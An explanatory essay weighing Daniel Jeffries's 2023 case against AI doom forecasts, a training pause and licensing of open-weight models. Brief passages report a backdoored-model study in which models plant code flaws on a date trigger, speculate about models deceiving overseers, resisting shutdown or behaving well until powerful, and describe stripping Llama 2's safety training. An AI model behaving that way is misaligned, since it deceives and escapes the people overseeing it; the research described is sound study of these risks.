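# Daniel Jeffries's 2023 case against AI doom arguments, a pause and limits on open models

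## Who is Daniel Jeffries, and what was he arguing against?

Daniel Jeffries is a technology writer and executive. In 2023 he argued that fears of human extinction from artificial intelligence had no basis, that AI becomes safe through use, and that people should stay free to download and modify powerful models. He made this case in his newsletter, Future History, and in threads on X. He had a stake in the outcome because, for at least part of that year, he was an executive at Stability AI, which gave away its image models and lobbied the US Congress for open releases.

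The dispute arose in the months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The company released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. A small group of researchers had long warned of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. By spring 2023, heads of AI companies and some of the field's best-known scientists were voicing the same worry, and people had begun asking one another for their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Jeffries calls people who think AI may well kill everyone "doomers", a label many of them reject.

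### From Linux to Stability AI

Jeffries came to AI from open source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. He started working with the free operating system Linux in 1998. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, he remembers recruiters telling him that all the jobs were in Solaris, a proprietary rival. He later joined Red Hat, a company built on Linux, when it had only 1,400 employees. Older administrators he pitched Linux to told him that nothing would ever displace Unix and that only proprietary software could be secure. Linux now runs the major clouds and almost every supercomputer. Having been right when confident experts were wrong shapes his writing about AI, and he sees every argument for keeping models closed as a repeat of what those administrators told him.

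He later became chief technology evangelist, roughly a public advocate, at Pachyderm, a data-science startup that Hewlett Packard Enterprise has since bought. In remarks that Pachyderm published, he mentions also running the AI Infrastructure Alliance. The Machine Learning Engineered podcast episode *The Future of ML and AI Infrastructure and Ethics with Dan Jeffries* credits him with founding it. According to DataRobot's *AI Infrastructure Alliance*, a group of AI startups formed the alliance in February 2021 so that their separate tools would fit together into one standard set. AI Magazine's *AI Infrastructure Alliance* (2026) still listed Jeffries as the alliance's managing director in May 2026.

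TWIML AI's *Dan Jeffries*, a podcast guest profile, describes him as founder and chief executive of Kentauros AI and "former Chief Intelligence Officer at Stability AI". The latter title is often shortened to "CIO", which some accounts spell out as chief information officer. Chief intelligence officer is very probably correct, because it appears in TWIML AI's older profile, from his time at the company, and in his own first-person biography in Eventible's *Top Rated Speakers*. He also writes for magazines. Freethink's contributor page, *Daniel Jeffries*, lists essays such as "No, AI won't take all the jobs" and "Technophobia has a body count".

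### His employer's stake in open models

In 2022, Stability AI and its research partners released Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. Anyone could download its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and then run or alter the model on their own machine. No company could later switch off those copies or take them back. Stability AI made this openness central to its identity. In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a statement in the record of a House of Representatives hearing on 17 May, the company committed to releasing its models "openly to promote access for all".

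Stability AI lobbied all year. Ahead of a Senate hearing on AI oversight that same May, the company sent senators a paper from its chief executive, Emad Mostaque. Stability AI's *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight* quotes his argument that open models improve safety by letting the public inspect them, keep the market competitive, and help the United States hold its lead. In July the company's policy chief, Ben Brooks, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Brooks (2023) described the company's aim as making "foundational AI technology accessible to all". His later statement to Senator Chuck Schumer's forum on AI was more accommodating in part, noting that the company had signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments. Stability AI accepted some oversight as long as models could still be released openly.

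A law requiring permission to publish powerful model weights would have threatened Stability AI's way of doing business. Jeffries's job there doesn't make him wrong, and his attachment to open software is decades older than the job. His interest matters mostly because he holds other people's interests against them. For example, he says a founder of Inflection AI, a rival company, owns 22,000 of the chips that train advanced models and wants to outlaw the best open models. He calls this regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to their own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to Stability AI as well.

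Jeffries's essay moves between open weights and open source without marking the difference. An open-weight model is any model whose weights the public can download. Open source in the strict sense allows no limits on what people do with the software, whereas Stable Diffusion came with a licence that prohibits unlawful, exploitative or misleading use. Many other models that their makers call open source come without the training code or the training data. "Open-weight" is therefore the safer term. A reader asked under the essay whether Jeffries was defending open weights or "actual true open source".

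### The proposals of 2023

The best known of the proposals was the pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute published in late March 2023. The nonprofit's founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. The signatories asked every AI lab to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

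In the longer term, the letter said, developers should build powerful systems only when there is good reason to expect beneficial effects and "manageable" risks. The greater a system's potential effects, the stronger that confidence should be. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard is very demanding, and six months was only the minimum, so somebody who doubted that such protocols could exist might sign the letter as a request for a much longer stop.

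The demand was otherwise narrow. Work on existing models could continue, and the signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general. But they did want new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The letter barely mentioned open models, apart from requesting systems that could help trace leaked models.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time of the first reports. The signatories named in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) include Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. Checks on the names were poor at first, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who firmly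 rejected such fears, appeared on the list for a while although he had never signed.

One of the genuine signatories was Emad Mostaque, Jeffries's chief executive at Stability AI. Seven weeks after asking for the pause, he was urging the Senate to protect open models. The two positions were fairly compatible. Stability AI's first open language models had three billion and seven billion parameters (another word for weights), against 175 billion for GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4, so a ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have stopped none of the company's work. A cynic could add that the ban would have given Stability AI time to catch up with the leaders.

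Others also opposed a pause, but their reasons varied. Kahn reports that Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because AI was already helping in health care and education, and because only governments could enforce it. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought the letter fed the hype about AI and distracted from existing harms. Narayanan also suspected that it would benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain. Jeffries shares Ng's enthusiasm for AI and Narayanan's suspicion, but he has little of Bender's concern with present harms.

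Eliezer Yudkowsky went much further than the pause letter. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, and he expects AI that is smarter than people to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like present methods. In an essay for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that he hadn't signed the letter because it was "asking for too little". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and a legal limit on computing power that would fall over time. He argued that states should be ready to enforce this with military action, including an airstrike on a data centre that broke the agreement. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, which is dismissive of such fears, complains that within days the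 discussion had moved from a six-month pause to bombing data centres.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no policy, so people could sign it whether they favoured a pause, opposed one, or thought open models were the best protection.

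Licensing, the last proposal, would require developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for a licensing agency at the May Senate hearing for which Mostaque had sent his paper, and in September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in their outline for an AI law. Licensing would not necessarily slow the leading companies much, since they can afford the lawyers. It threatens open models more than the other three proposals do, because a regulator might well refuse to license weights that nobody can take back once they are released. How justified a refusal would be depends on the model's marginal risk, which is the danger its release adds beyond what people could already do without it.

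Altman's record shows how much these positions differ. Cybernetic Forests' *We Need To Come Back From The Future* notes that he signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, and that he reportedly wanted future models regulated but thought regulating or banning existing ones would be a big mistake. The Future of Life Institute later moved closer to Yudkowsky's position. AI Safety Newsletter reports that a newer letter from the institute, with over 50,000 signatories, calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for building it.

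Jeffries ignores most of these differences. His essay describes the enemies of open AI as "a loosely knit collection of gamers, breakers and legal moat makers". They include company heads who want licences, "AI Doomsday cultists", and the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have paid for much of the research on AI risk. He ties that movement to Sam Bankman-Fried, a crypto entrepreneur who donated to its causes and whose exchange collapsed in fraud. He also singles out the president of MIRI, who he says puts the chance of extinction at 95 percent and demands that all AI research stop. He writes that all these people want "a total ban, or horribly burdensome restrictions".

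Jeffries says most of his opponents are "not bad people", and he doesn't oppose all regulation. He would hold self-driving cars to a higher standard of risk assessment because a car can kill someone. But hardly anyone besides Yudkowsky wants a total ban, and the essay doesn't account for people like Mostaque, who signed the pause letter and ran a company devoted to open models. An argument against a permanent worldwide shutdown may not work against licensing a few of the largest training runs, so each of his arguments needs to be matched to the proposal it is meant to defeat.

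### What he wrote, and when

Jeffries began publicly attacking AI fears while he was still at Stability AI. On 28 April 2023, a month after the pause letter, he appeared as the company's CIO on *A Smarter World*, an episode of the podcast The Futurists, to talk about "doomsayers" and the overblown fear of AI. He posted a thread on X about technological progress on 1 June, two days after the extinction statement.

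Jeffries published *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, his fullest treatment of the subject, in autumn 2023. The essay discusses how OpenAI built the image model DALL-E 3, announced on 20 September, and Malcolm (2023) replied to a forwarded copy on 31 October, Central European Time, so it must have appeared between those dates. Whether Jeffries still worked for Stability AI by then is unclear. Malcolm's reply was posted on nettime, a mailing list for criticism of internet culture. A week after it, a list member who signs as lynx (2023) responded to the essay almost passage by passage. Jeffries had written that believers in an AI apocalypse "don't get to make the rules for the rest of us", and lynx replied that both sides were being ideological, since those believers could say the same of him.

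Jeffries reached his largest audience with a thread on 31 December 2023 that compared fears of AI with the old campaigns against coffee. He used coffee as his reference class, the set of past cases a person uses to predict how a new one will turn out. Mowshowitz (2024) reported more than 800,000 views for the thread in *AI #45* and collected a page of mocking replies.

Jeffries wrote the autumn essay only about half a year after the pause letter appeared, but he never mentions the letter in it. Readers therefore have to infer his opposition to a pause from his general arguments, especially his claims that nobody can meaningfully estimate the chance of extinction and that developers find a technology's faults only after they release it.

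## Do his objections to extinction forecasts and a pause hold?

Jeffries writes that any p(doom) figure, an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, is "totally made up" because people have "no predictive formula, no statistical model, no actual rubric" for reaching it.

His example is the 95 percent that he attributes to MIRI's president. But the remark he quotes describes a debate among alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, over whether the chance is "more like 20% or 95%". It doesn't give 95 percent as the speaker's own estimate. Jeffries gives no name, date or place for the quotation. The most likely speaker is Nate Soares, since the podcast Clearer Thinking introduces him as MIRI's president and You On AI's *Nate Soares* dates his appointment to 2023, but this is unconfirmed.

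Soares shares some of Jeffries's irritation. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for his book with Yudkowsky, criticizes people in Silicon Valley for trading p(doom) numbers "a bit like baseball cards". It adds that even a 5 percent chance of killing everybody would be cause for extreme alarm.

### Do the numbers rest on anything?

Models of the kind Jeffries says don't exist were available when he wrote. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published one in 2021, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He split the catastrophe into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it, and gave each a probability by 2070:

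- 65 percent that people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically
- 80 percent that they will have strong incentives to do so
- 40 percent that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones
- 65 percent that some unsafe systems will seek power in very harmful ways
- 40 percent that this will end with all of humanity disempowered
- 95 percent that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe

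Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5 percent. He later raised his estimate above 10 percent, and according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, reviewers who used his model arrived at different probabilities.

So a rubric exists, but every number in it is a judgement, and no experiment shows which figures to use. Doubling just the two 40 percent figures would quadruple the result, to about 20 percent. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates used ranges instead of single figures. He concluded that people should move towards the lower end of what they already believe, and that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk.

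People who defend these estimates treat a probability as a degree of belief. Someone who says 20 percent regards odds of four to one against as a fair bet. Such beliefs still have to obey the rules of probability, because a person whose numbers break them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Forecasters can also earn trust through their track record, since about a fifth of the events that a good forecaster calls 20 percent likely do happen. That test is hard to apply to extinction, which could happen only once and would leave nobody to check the forecast.

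Forecasters' records on other questions help a little in judging extinction forecasts, but they don't strongly support either side. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which the median expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on short-term political questions, gave it about 0.4 percent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2 percent. The two groups argued for months, but few people changed their minds.

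Other critics have turned the disagreement among AI researchers into a better objection than Jeffries's. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares the researchers to cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure at anywhere from 0.1 to 99 percent. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that no data single out one correct probability for an event without precedent, and that unlimited computing power wouldn't supply the missing data. Both objections accept that people can build models of the risk, but deny that there is any reason to expect those models to agree.

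That is equally damaging to anyone who claims to be 95 percent sure and to anyone who is sure the risk is negligible, as Jeffries seems to be when he compares it to an alien invasion. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* gives the example of early 2020, when commentators wrote that the coronavirus probably wouldn't become a disaster. If "probably" left a 10 percent chance of a pandemic that would wreck the world economy, they should have put that chance in the headline.

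### Is the doom case circular, or impossible to refute?

Jeffries also says that arguments for an AI apocalypse fall into the Münchhausen trilemma. Anyone who tries to justify a belief, and then each justification in turn, must keep giving reasons forever, return to something they have already said, or stop at a claim they won't defend. The philosopher Hans Albert named the trilemma in 1968 after the baron in the tall tale who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Albert concluded that no belief has a final foundation and that people should expose their beliefs to criticism instead.

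The trilemma therefore doesn't count against any one belief more than another. Jeffries rests his own case on the claim that "more intelligence is good". He could support it by pointing to better medicine and safer cars, but if asked why past benefits should carry over to machines cleverer than the people who run them, he too would have to keep giving reasons, argue in a circle or stop at an unsupported assumption.

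Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI, declined to sign the pause letter, but in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* he called Yudkowsky's case for doom "intellectually consistent, with conclusions that follow neatly from premises". He doubted the premises. He saw too many gaps in the story that starts with training GPT-5 and ends with everyone dead, and could as easily imagine one in which the model saves the world from human stupidity.

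Jeffries's more serious charge is that nobody can refute the prediction because the event "hasn't or won't happen", but that is true of any warning about the future. It would be fairer to ask believers what they expect to see before extinction. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they found no evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The three aren't neutral, since their critics say their work will destroy the world.

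One common defence of extinction forecasts is that an end point can be easier to predict than the route to it. A commenter under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* points out that anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will win, even though no human can predict its moves. Likewise, nobody knows when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour. Both examples are correct, but chess players have seen Stockfish win thousands of games and physicists have measured vast numbers of atoms, whereas nobody has watched a superhuman AI compete with humanity.

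Researchers can already test some parts of the doom case, such as whether models deceive their overseers or resist being shut down. If a long series of increasingly capable models did neither, even when they had the chance, that would count heavily against the doom case.

### A tiny faction that talks like a cult?

Jeffries describes people who argue about p(doom) as a "small echo chamber faction" of alignment researchers, who are a tiny fraction of AI researchers. That was roughly right about people who think doom is nearly certain, but wrong about people who take the possibility seriously.

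The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results from autumn 2023, when the group surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 5 percent. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. Even so, 68 percent thought superhuman AI more likely to turn out well than badly.

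Surveys like this have weaknesses. In *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business* (2023), the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt attacked the "dubious survey stats" behind a popular claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction. That figure came from the 2022 round, in which only 162 people answered the relevant question. The 2023 sample was far larger, but only about 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. Their answers also depended on the wording. Their median date for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but it was 2116 when the question was about every occupation. The survey is good evidence that worry was common among researchers, but it gives little indication of how large the danger is.

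A smaller, newer survey of 111 AI experts, Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), may help explain the disagreement. It found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power would be useful to systems with very different goals. The least worried experts tended to know the fewest such concepts. This could be because studying the arguments persuades people, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

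By September 2026, the faction worried about AI catastrophe included some very senior people at AI companies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Some readers took Hubinger's post for marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. That suspicion is fair, but people with these worries now have influence over the companies building AI.

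Jeffries's cult charge rests mostly on vocabulary. He cites a review of a book about how cults bind members with insider language, and concludes that nobody has to answer the doom argument on its merits. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, also list quasi-religious talk of godlike machines and end times as a warning sign, although they grant that many critics of AI argue reasonably. Jeffries uses the language of a movement too, telling his readers at the end that they are "the revolution". Resemblance to a cult is a reason for suspicion, as are the hundreds of false predictions that the world would end, but it can't show that an argument is false.

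Cults also tend to punish dissent, but people worried about AI often disagree in public. In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander collected estimates of extinction risk ranging from Aaronson's 2 percent to Yudkowsky's more than 90 percent in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible, but argues that MIRI's near-certainty fails under scrutiny and has damaged the credibility of the whole issue.

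### Does AI have to go wrong in public first?

Jeffries's argument against waiting is much better than his argument about numbers. He says that even a million brilliant hackers in a room wouldn't think of every way to abuse a system. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, people tricked it, attacked it and posted its mistakes, and the company used their posts to improve the model and its safeguards. He also cites an example from Fortune: OpenAI had feared that people would use GPT-3 for political disinformation, but the most common malicious use was advertising spam. The company also hadn't foreseen that people would use the model to write programs.

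ChatGPT is a fair example of how developers find ordinary faults. GPT-3 is a weaker example, because the most common misuse isn't necessarily the most harmful, and the disinformation did come later. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that were using its models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them.

Jeffries directs the argument at people who want a guarantee that AI is "100% safe", but hardly anyone was asking for that. The pause letter referred to manageable risks, though it set a high standard of proof. Even Yudkowsky wrote, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that by safety he meant "not perfect safety" but only that AI shouldn't kill literally everyone.

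Trial and error also works only if people survive their errors, and Yudkowsky's central claim is that if they get superhuman AI wrong on the first try, nobody will be around to learn from it. A commenter under Aaronson's post compares this to the first nuclear explosion, which some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere. They checked by calculation instead of setting off a small bomb. AI researchers have no theory that would let them do the same, so they may need experiments even if experiments are dangerous.

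The disagreement is about how AI would fail. Jeffries's method of fixing faults as they appear can work if failures worsen gradually, because each one is then a warning. But he doesn't consider that a system might behave well until it is powerful enough to misbehave, in which case a long record of repaired faults may offer no protection.

Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the open research group EleutherAI, argued more carefully for continued experiments in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023). She agreed that alignment matters but argued that a pause would harm it, because researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. She also argued that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so capability could jump suddenly when it ended, and that some of the work would move underground or to countries with looser rules. She was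 optimistic about control because developers can inspect and adjust every number inside a neural network, which parents can't do with a child's brain.

Later that year, Belrose and Quintin Pope expanded her reasons for optimism in *AI Is Easy to Control*, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on "AI Is Easy to Control"* (2023). Byrnes pointed out that being able to read the numbers isn't the same as understanding them. He also thought the optimism might not survive a change in how developers train AI, and that even if control were easy, some people wouldn't bother with it. His reply weakens her case for confidence in alignment but doesn't remove the danger of a sudden jump, which depends on the length of the pause. Six months of stored-up progress is a modest jump, but twenty years' worth could be enormous.

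### What would six months cost?

Driving is Jeffries's most concrete example of the harm delay could do. Human drivers kill 1.35 million people a year, he writes, and if AI cut that to a quarter, about a million more people would live each year. A six-month delay would then mean about half a million more deaths.

Half a million people are about 0.006 percent of a world population of 8.2 billion. If a six-month pause lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.006 percentage points, or about one in 16,000, it would therefore save as many lives, on average, as were lost because of it.

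The calculation assumes that a pause on large language models would delay self-driving cars, which is doubtful. The pause letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and companies could have kept developing driving software. The calculation also assumes that AI would bring this improvement to roads everywhere, that a six-month pause would postpone it by exactly six months, and that only people alive today count. Most importantly, it assumes that a pause would reduce the risk. If Belrose is right, a pause would increase the risk, leaving no benefit to weigh against the road deaths.

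Leaving out AI's other benefits favours the pause, but including them changes the result less than one might expect. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If a six-month pause postponed a technology that would prevent every one of those deaths, 30 million more people would die, and the break-even point would rise to about 0.4 percentage points. Jeffries has a stronger case against Yudkowsky, who thinks making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. A delay that long would lead to some 30 million avoidable deaths on the roads alone, and the delay to new medicines would add to that total.

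Jeffries would presumably reject this calculation, because a reduction of 0.006 percentage points is as invented as a 95 percent chance of doom. He could add that multiplying a tiny probability by everyone on Earth will justify stopping almost anything, which is a serious problem with such calculations. But when he calls AI "a risk worth taking", he is also weighing risks against benefits. If he opposes a six-month pause because of the road deaths, he is in effect betting that it would lower the risk of extinction by less than one in 16,000. Belrose and Pope, who are optimists, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. If such a takeover killed everyone, a pause that removed a hundredth of that risk would more than make up for the road deaths.

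Jeffries also compares AI with falling in love, starting a company and getting into a car. People mostly choose those risks and bear the losses themselves. Cars are an exception because drivers also kill pedestrians, which is partly why states require licenses. Another commenter under Aaronson's post felt "strapped to a parachute and pushed out of an airplane" without permission. Jeffries praises free societies for letting people "take on risk for themselves", but a laboratory that trains a dangerous model imposes risk on everyone. A pause would also harm people who hadn't agreed to it, including the victims of future crashes that AI might have prevented. Since either choice could harm people without their consent, the decision seems to belong more to governments than to AI companies.

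### Stopping before release

Jeffries presents a choice between imagining problems behind closed doors and releasing the product. He leaves out the option of testing the product in the laboratory and being able to stop if something goes wrong.

Suppose an unreleased model got onto the internet against its developers' wishes, and they paused training until they had fixed the flaw that allowed it. They would have discovered the flaw by running a real system, as Jeffries recommends, but without the public's help. Users would have found it only after the danger had begun.

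In 2026, employees of AI laboratories signed a letter on pacing frontier AI development, so some of the people doing this work are now concerned about its speed. Their letter can't establish how dangerous the work is, and a pause by one laboratory wouldn't bind the others. It is still unknown whether rival laboratories would all stop together for six months, as the pause letter asked.

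## Are open models safer, as he argued?

Jeffries argues for open models mainly from the history of software. In the 1990s and early 2000s, he writes, Microsoft and a smaller company, SCO, wanted to destroy Linux, and Microsoft's leaders called it "communism" and "cancer". Linux won anyway, and most of Microsoft's cloud business now runs on it. He thinks it won because it was open, since more people can find and repair a program's flaws when anyone can read its code.

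Jeffries argues that openness also makes cryptography safer. Governments protect their secrets with published algorithms, because mathematicians can search those for weaknesses, whereas algorithms designed in secret tend to fail once attackers study them. He also thinks companies are poor guardians. Equifax, a credit bureau, leaked the personal data of about half of Americans and is still in business. He argues that even an honest organization can't promise to stay honest, because its staff will change, and that licensing AI developers would entrench a handful of such companies that the public would struggle to get rid of.

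He adds that OpenAI couldn't have built its products without open work, such as Google's published research on the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. But most of his examples are programs or research papers, which few licensing proposals would affect. The only released model among them is a component of Stable Diffusion, which he says OpenAI used in training DALL-E 3.

### Does openness make software safe?

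Jeffries's claim that open source is the basis of "90% of the world's software" is about right if it means that most programs contain some open code. Synopsys, which audits software for other firms, found open source components in 96 percent of the 1,703 commercial codebases it examined in 2022, and those components made up about three-quarters of the code. The sample wasn't random, since many of the audits were for company takeovers. Synopsys also found known security flaws in 84 percent of the codebases it checked for them, so wide use is weak evidence of safety.

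Publishing code lets more people find its flaws, but only if someone looks. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source program that encrypted much of the web's traffic, after it had been in the published code for two years. A 2024 case supports Jeffries's argument better. An attacker spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool, and then hid a back door in it. A Microsoft engineer noticed that logins were taking half a second too long, investigated, and exposed the back door before it reached most Linux systems. Finding it would have been much harder without the source code.

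Cryptographers have had similar successes. In 2022 two mathematicians broke SIKE, a candidate for the new US encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers, in about an hour on a single processor core. Public review had caught the weakness before SIKE could become a standard. But public cryptography depends on keeping the key secret. Since Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle in 1883, designers have assumed that the enemy knows the algorithm but not the key. An open model has no equivalent secret to withhold from a criminal who downloads its weights.

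Equifax is an awkward example for Jeffries. The attackers got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, an open source program for building websites. The developers of Struts had published a patch about two months earlier, but Equifax hadn't installed it. The company guarded its data badly, but the patch would have protected the public, and released models lack such patches.

Openness can also help attackers directly. Fixes for Firefox, an open source browser, can appear in its public code before users receive the update. GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, according to *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

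### Weights are not source code

A programmer who finds a bug in Linux can point to the faulty line and propose a replacement, but nobody can read through the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights to find the ones that would make it help a poisoner. The reader who asked Jeffries which kind of openness he meant compared a model to "a free binary-only compiler". A compiler turns a programmer's code into a program that runs, and a binary-only one comes without its own source code. The reader wrote that people can use it for anything but can't make it themselves from scratch.

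Some developers publish their training data and code as well as their models' weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for such models and lists several, including EleutherAI's Pythia. The best-known open models don't meet this standard. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. The comparison with Linux therefore best fits a small group of models that worry lawmakers least.

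Even complete openness wouldn't show how a model will behave. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to plant security flaws when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behaviour. A later experiment partly supports Jeffries, because Anthropic researchers detected these models with simple measurements of their internal activity. Outsiders need a model's weights to make such measurements, so he is right that open models help researchers study how AI works.

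Repairs are a bigger difference between open models and Linux. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't withdraw the old one. Old versions of Linux also stay on the internet, but most people who run Linux want the repair because the flaw endangers them. Someone who uses a model to write malware has no reason to install better safeguards, because they benefit from the missing ones and the harm falls on other people.

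Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies, supports open models and repeats nearly every point of Jeffries's comparison with open source software. But its signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

### The case for regulating open models

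About two months after Jeffries's essay, David Evan Harris argued the opposite case in detail in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023), though he wasn't replying to Jeffries. Harris had worked for Meta and taught at the University of California, Berkeley. He had also long supported open source, so it is hard to dismiss him as being like the system administrators who laughed at Linux.

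Meta had released its model Llama 2 with a 27-page guide to responsible use. Other developers stripped out the safety training and published the result as "Llama 2 Uncensored". One of Harris's students installed it on a laptop in 15 minutes and got answers to questions about building a bomb and killing as many people as possible with $100,000. Another developer retrained a model from EleutherAI on posts from a notorious internet forum to make it produce hate speech. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, removed it after more than 1,500 downloads, but copies remained available elsewhere.

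Harris granted that people can also trick closed models into misbehaving. But the company that runs a closed model can fix the weakness, limit how much each customer produces and shut down abusive accounts, while nobody can do that to a model on a criminal's own computer. He wanted a pause on new open releases until developers could show that removing the safeguards would take about as much effort as training a similar model from scratch. After that, he wanted licensing, independent audits and legal liability for misuse that developers could reasonably foresee.

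Harris's suggested thresholds show that the threat Jeffries saw to open models was real. A model would count as higher risk if it cost more than $100,000 to train, had more than 10 billion parameters, or could produce highly realistic images. The largest version of Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters, and Stable Diffusion was built to make realistic images. Harris said he wanted open models to flourish eventually, but under these criteria a regulator could have blocked most of the notable ones of 2023.

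### What does a release add?

The answer about bombs is weaker evidence than it looks, because bomb instructions were on the internet long before Llama 2 and Harris describes the model's answers as "not fully coherent". A fair test would measure only the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release added. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reviewed the research on misuse of open models and found that it mostly couldn't show how large that risk was. The US Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion that July, after the public consultation that Harris had hoped would lead to restrictions. The department found too little evidence to justify limiting open weights and advised the government to watch for risks and prepare to act.

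That judgement was about the models of 2024. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), cites work by Britain's AI Security Institute to argue that what matters is how close a model is to the frontier in dangerous skills. The firm thinks the case for restrictions becomes much stronger once models consistently beat human experts at hacking. Even then, it expects restrictions to stop mainly weaker attackers, because a state can train its own model or steal one.

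Marginal risk should therefore vary greatly between releases. The first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level of skill may add a lot of risk, because people could previously get that skill only from companies that monitor their customers. An equally capable model released a month later adds very little. Neither a single rule for all open models nor Jeffries's blanket defence of them accounts for this difference.

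Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching group fast.ai, argued a few months before Jeffries, and more carefully, that restrictions would create a danger of their own. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) starts from the point that nobody can build a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, that is impossible to misuse. A regulator who wants to prevent misuse of a model must therefore keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service. The staff of a few companies would still have the full version. If AI became as powerful as the people asking for licences expected, those companies could become more powerful than any state.

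Howard also doubted that models would stay secret. A model is a file of numbers that a thief can copy, and training a new one cost perhaps $100 million, which most large companies could afford. He proposed regulating what people do with models, requiring disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and securing dangerous equipment such as machines that print DNA.

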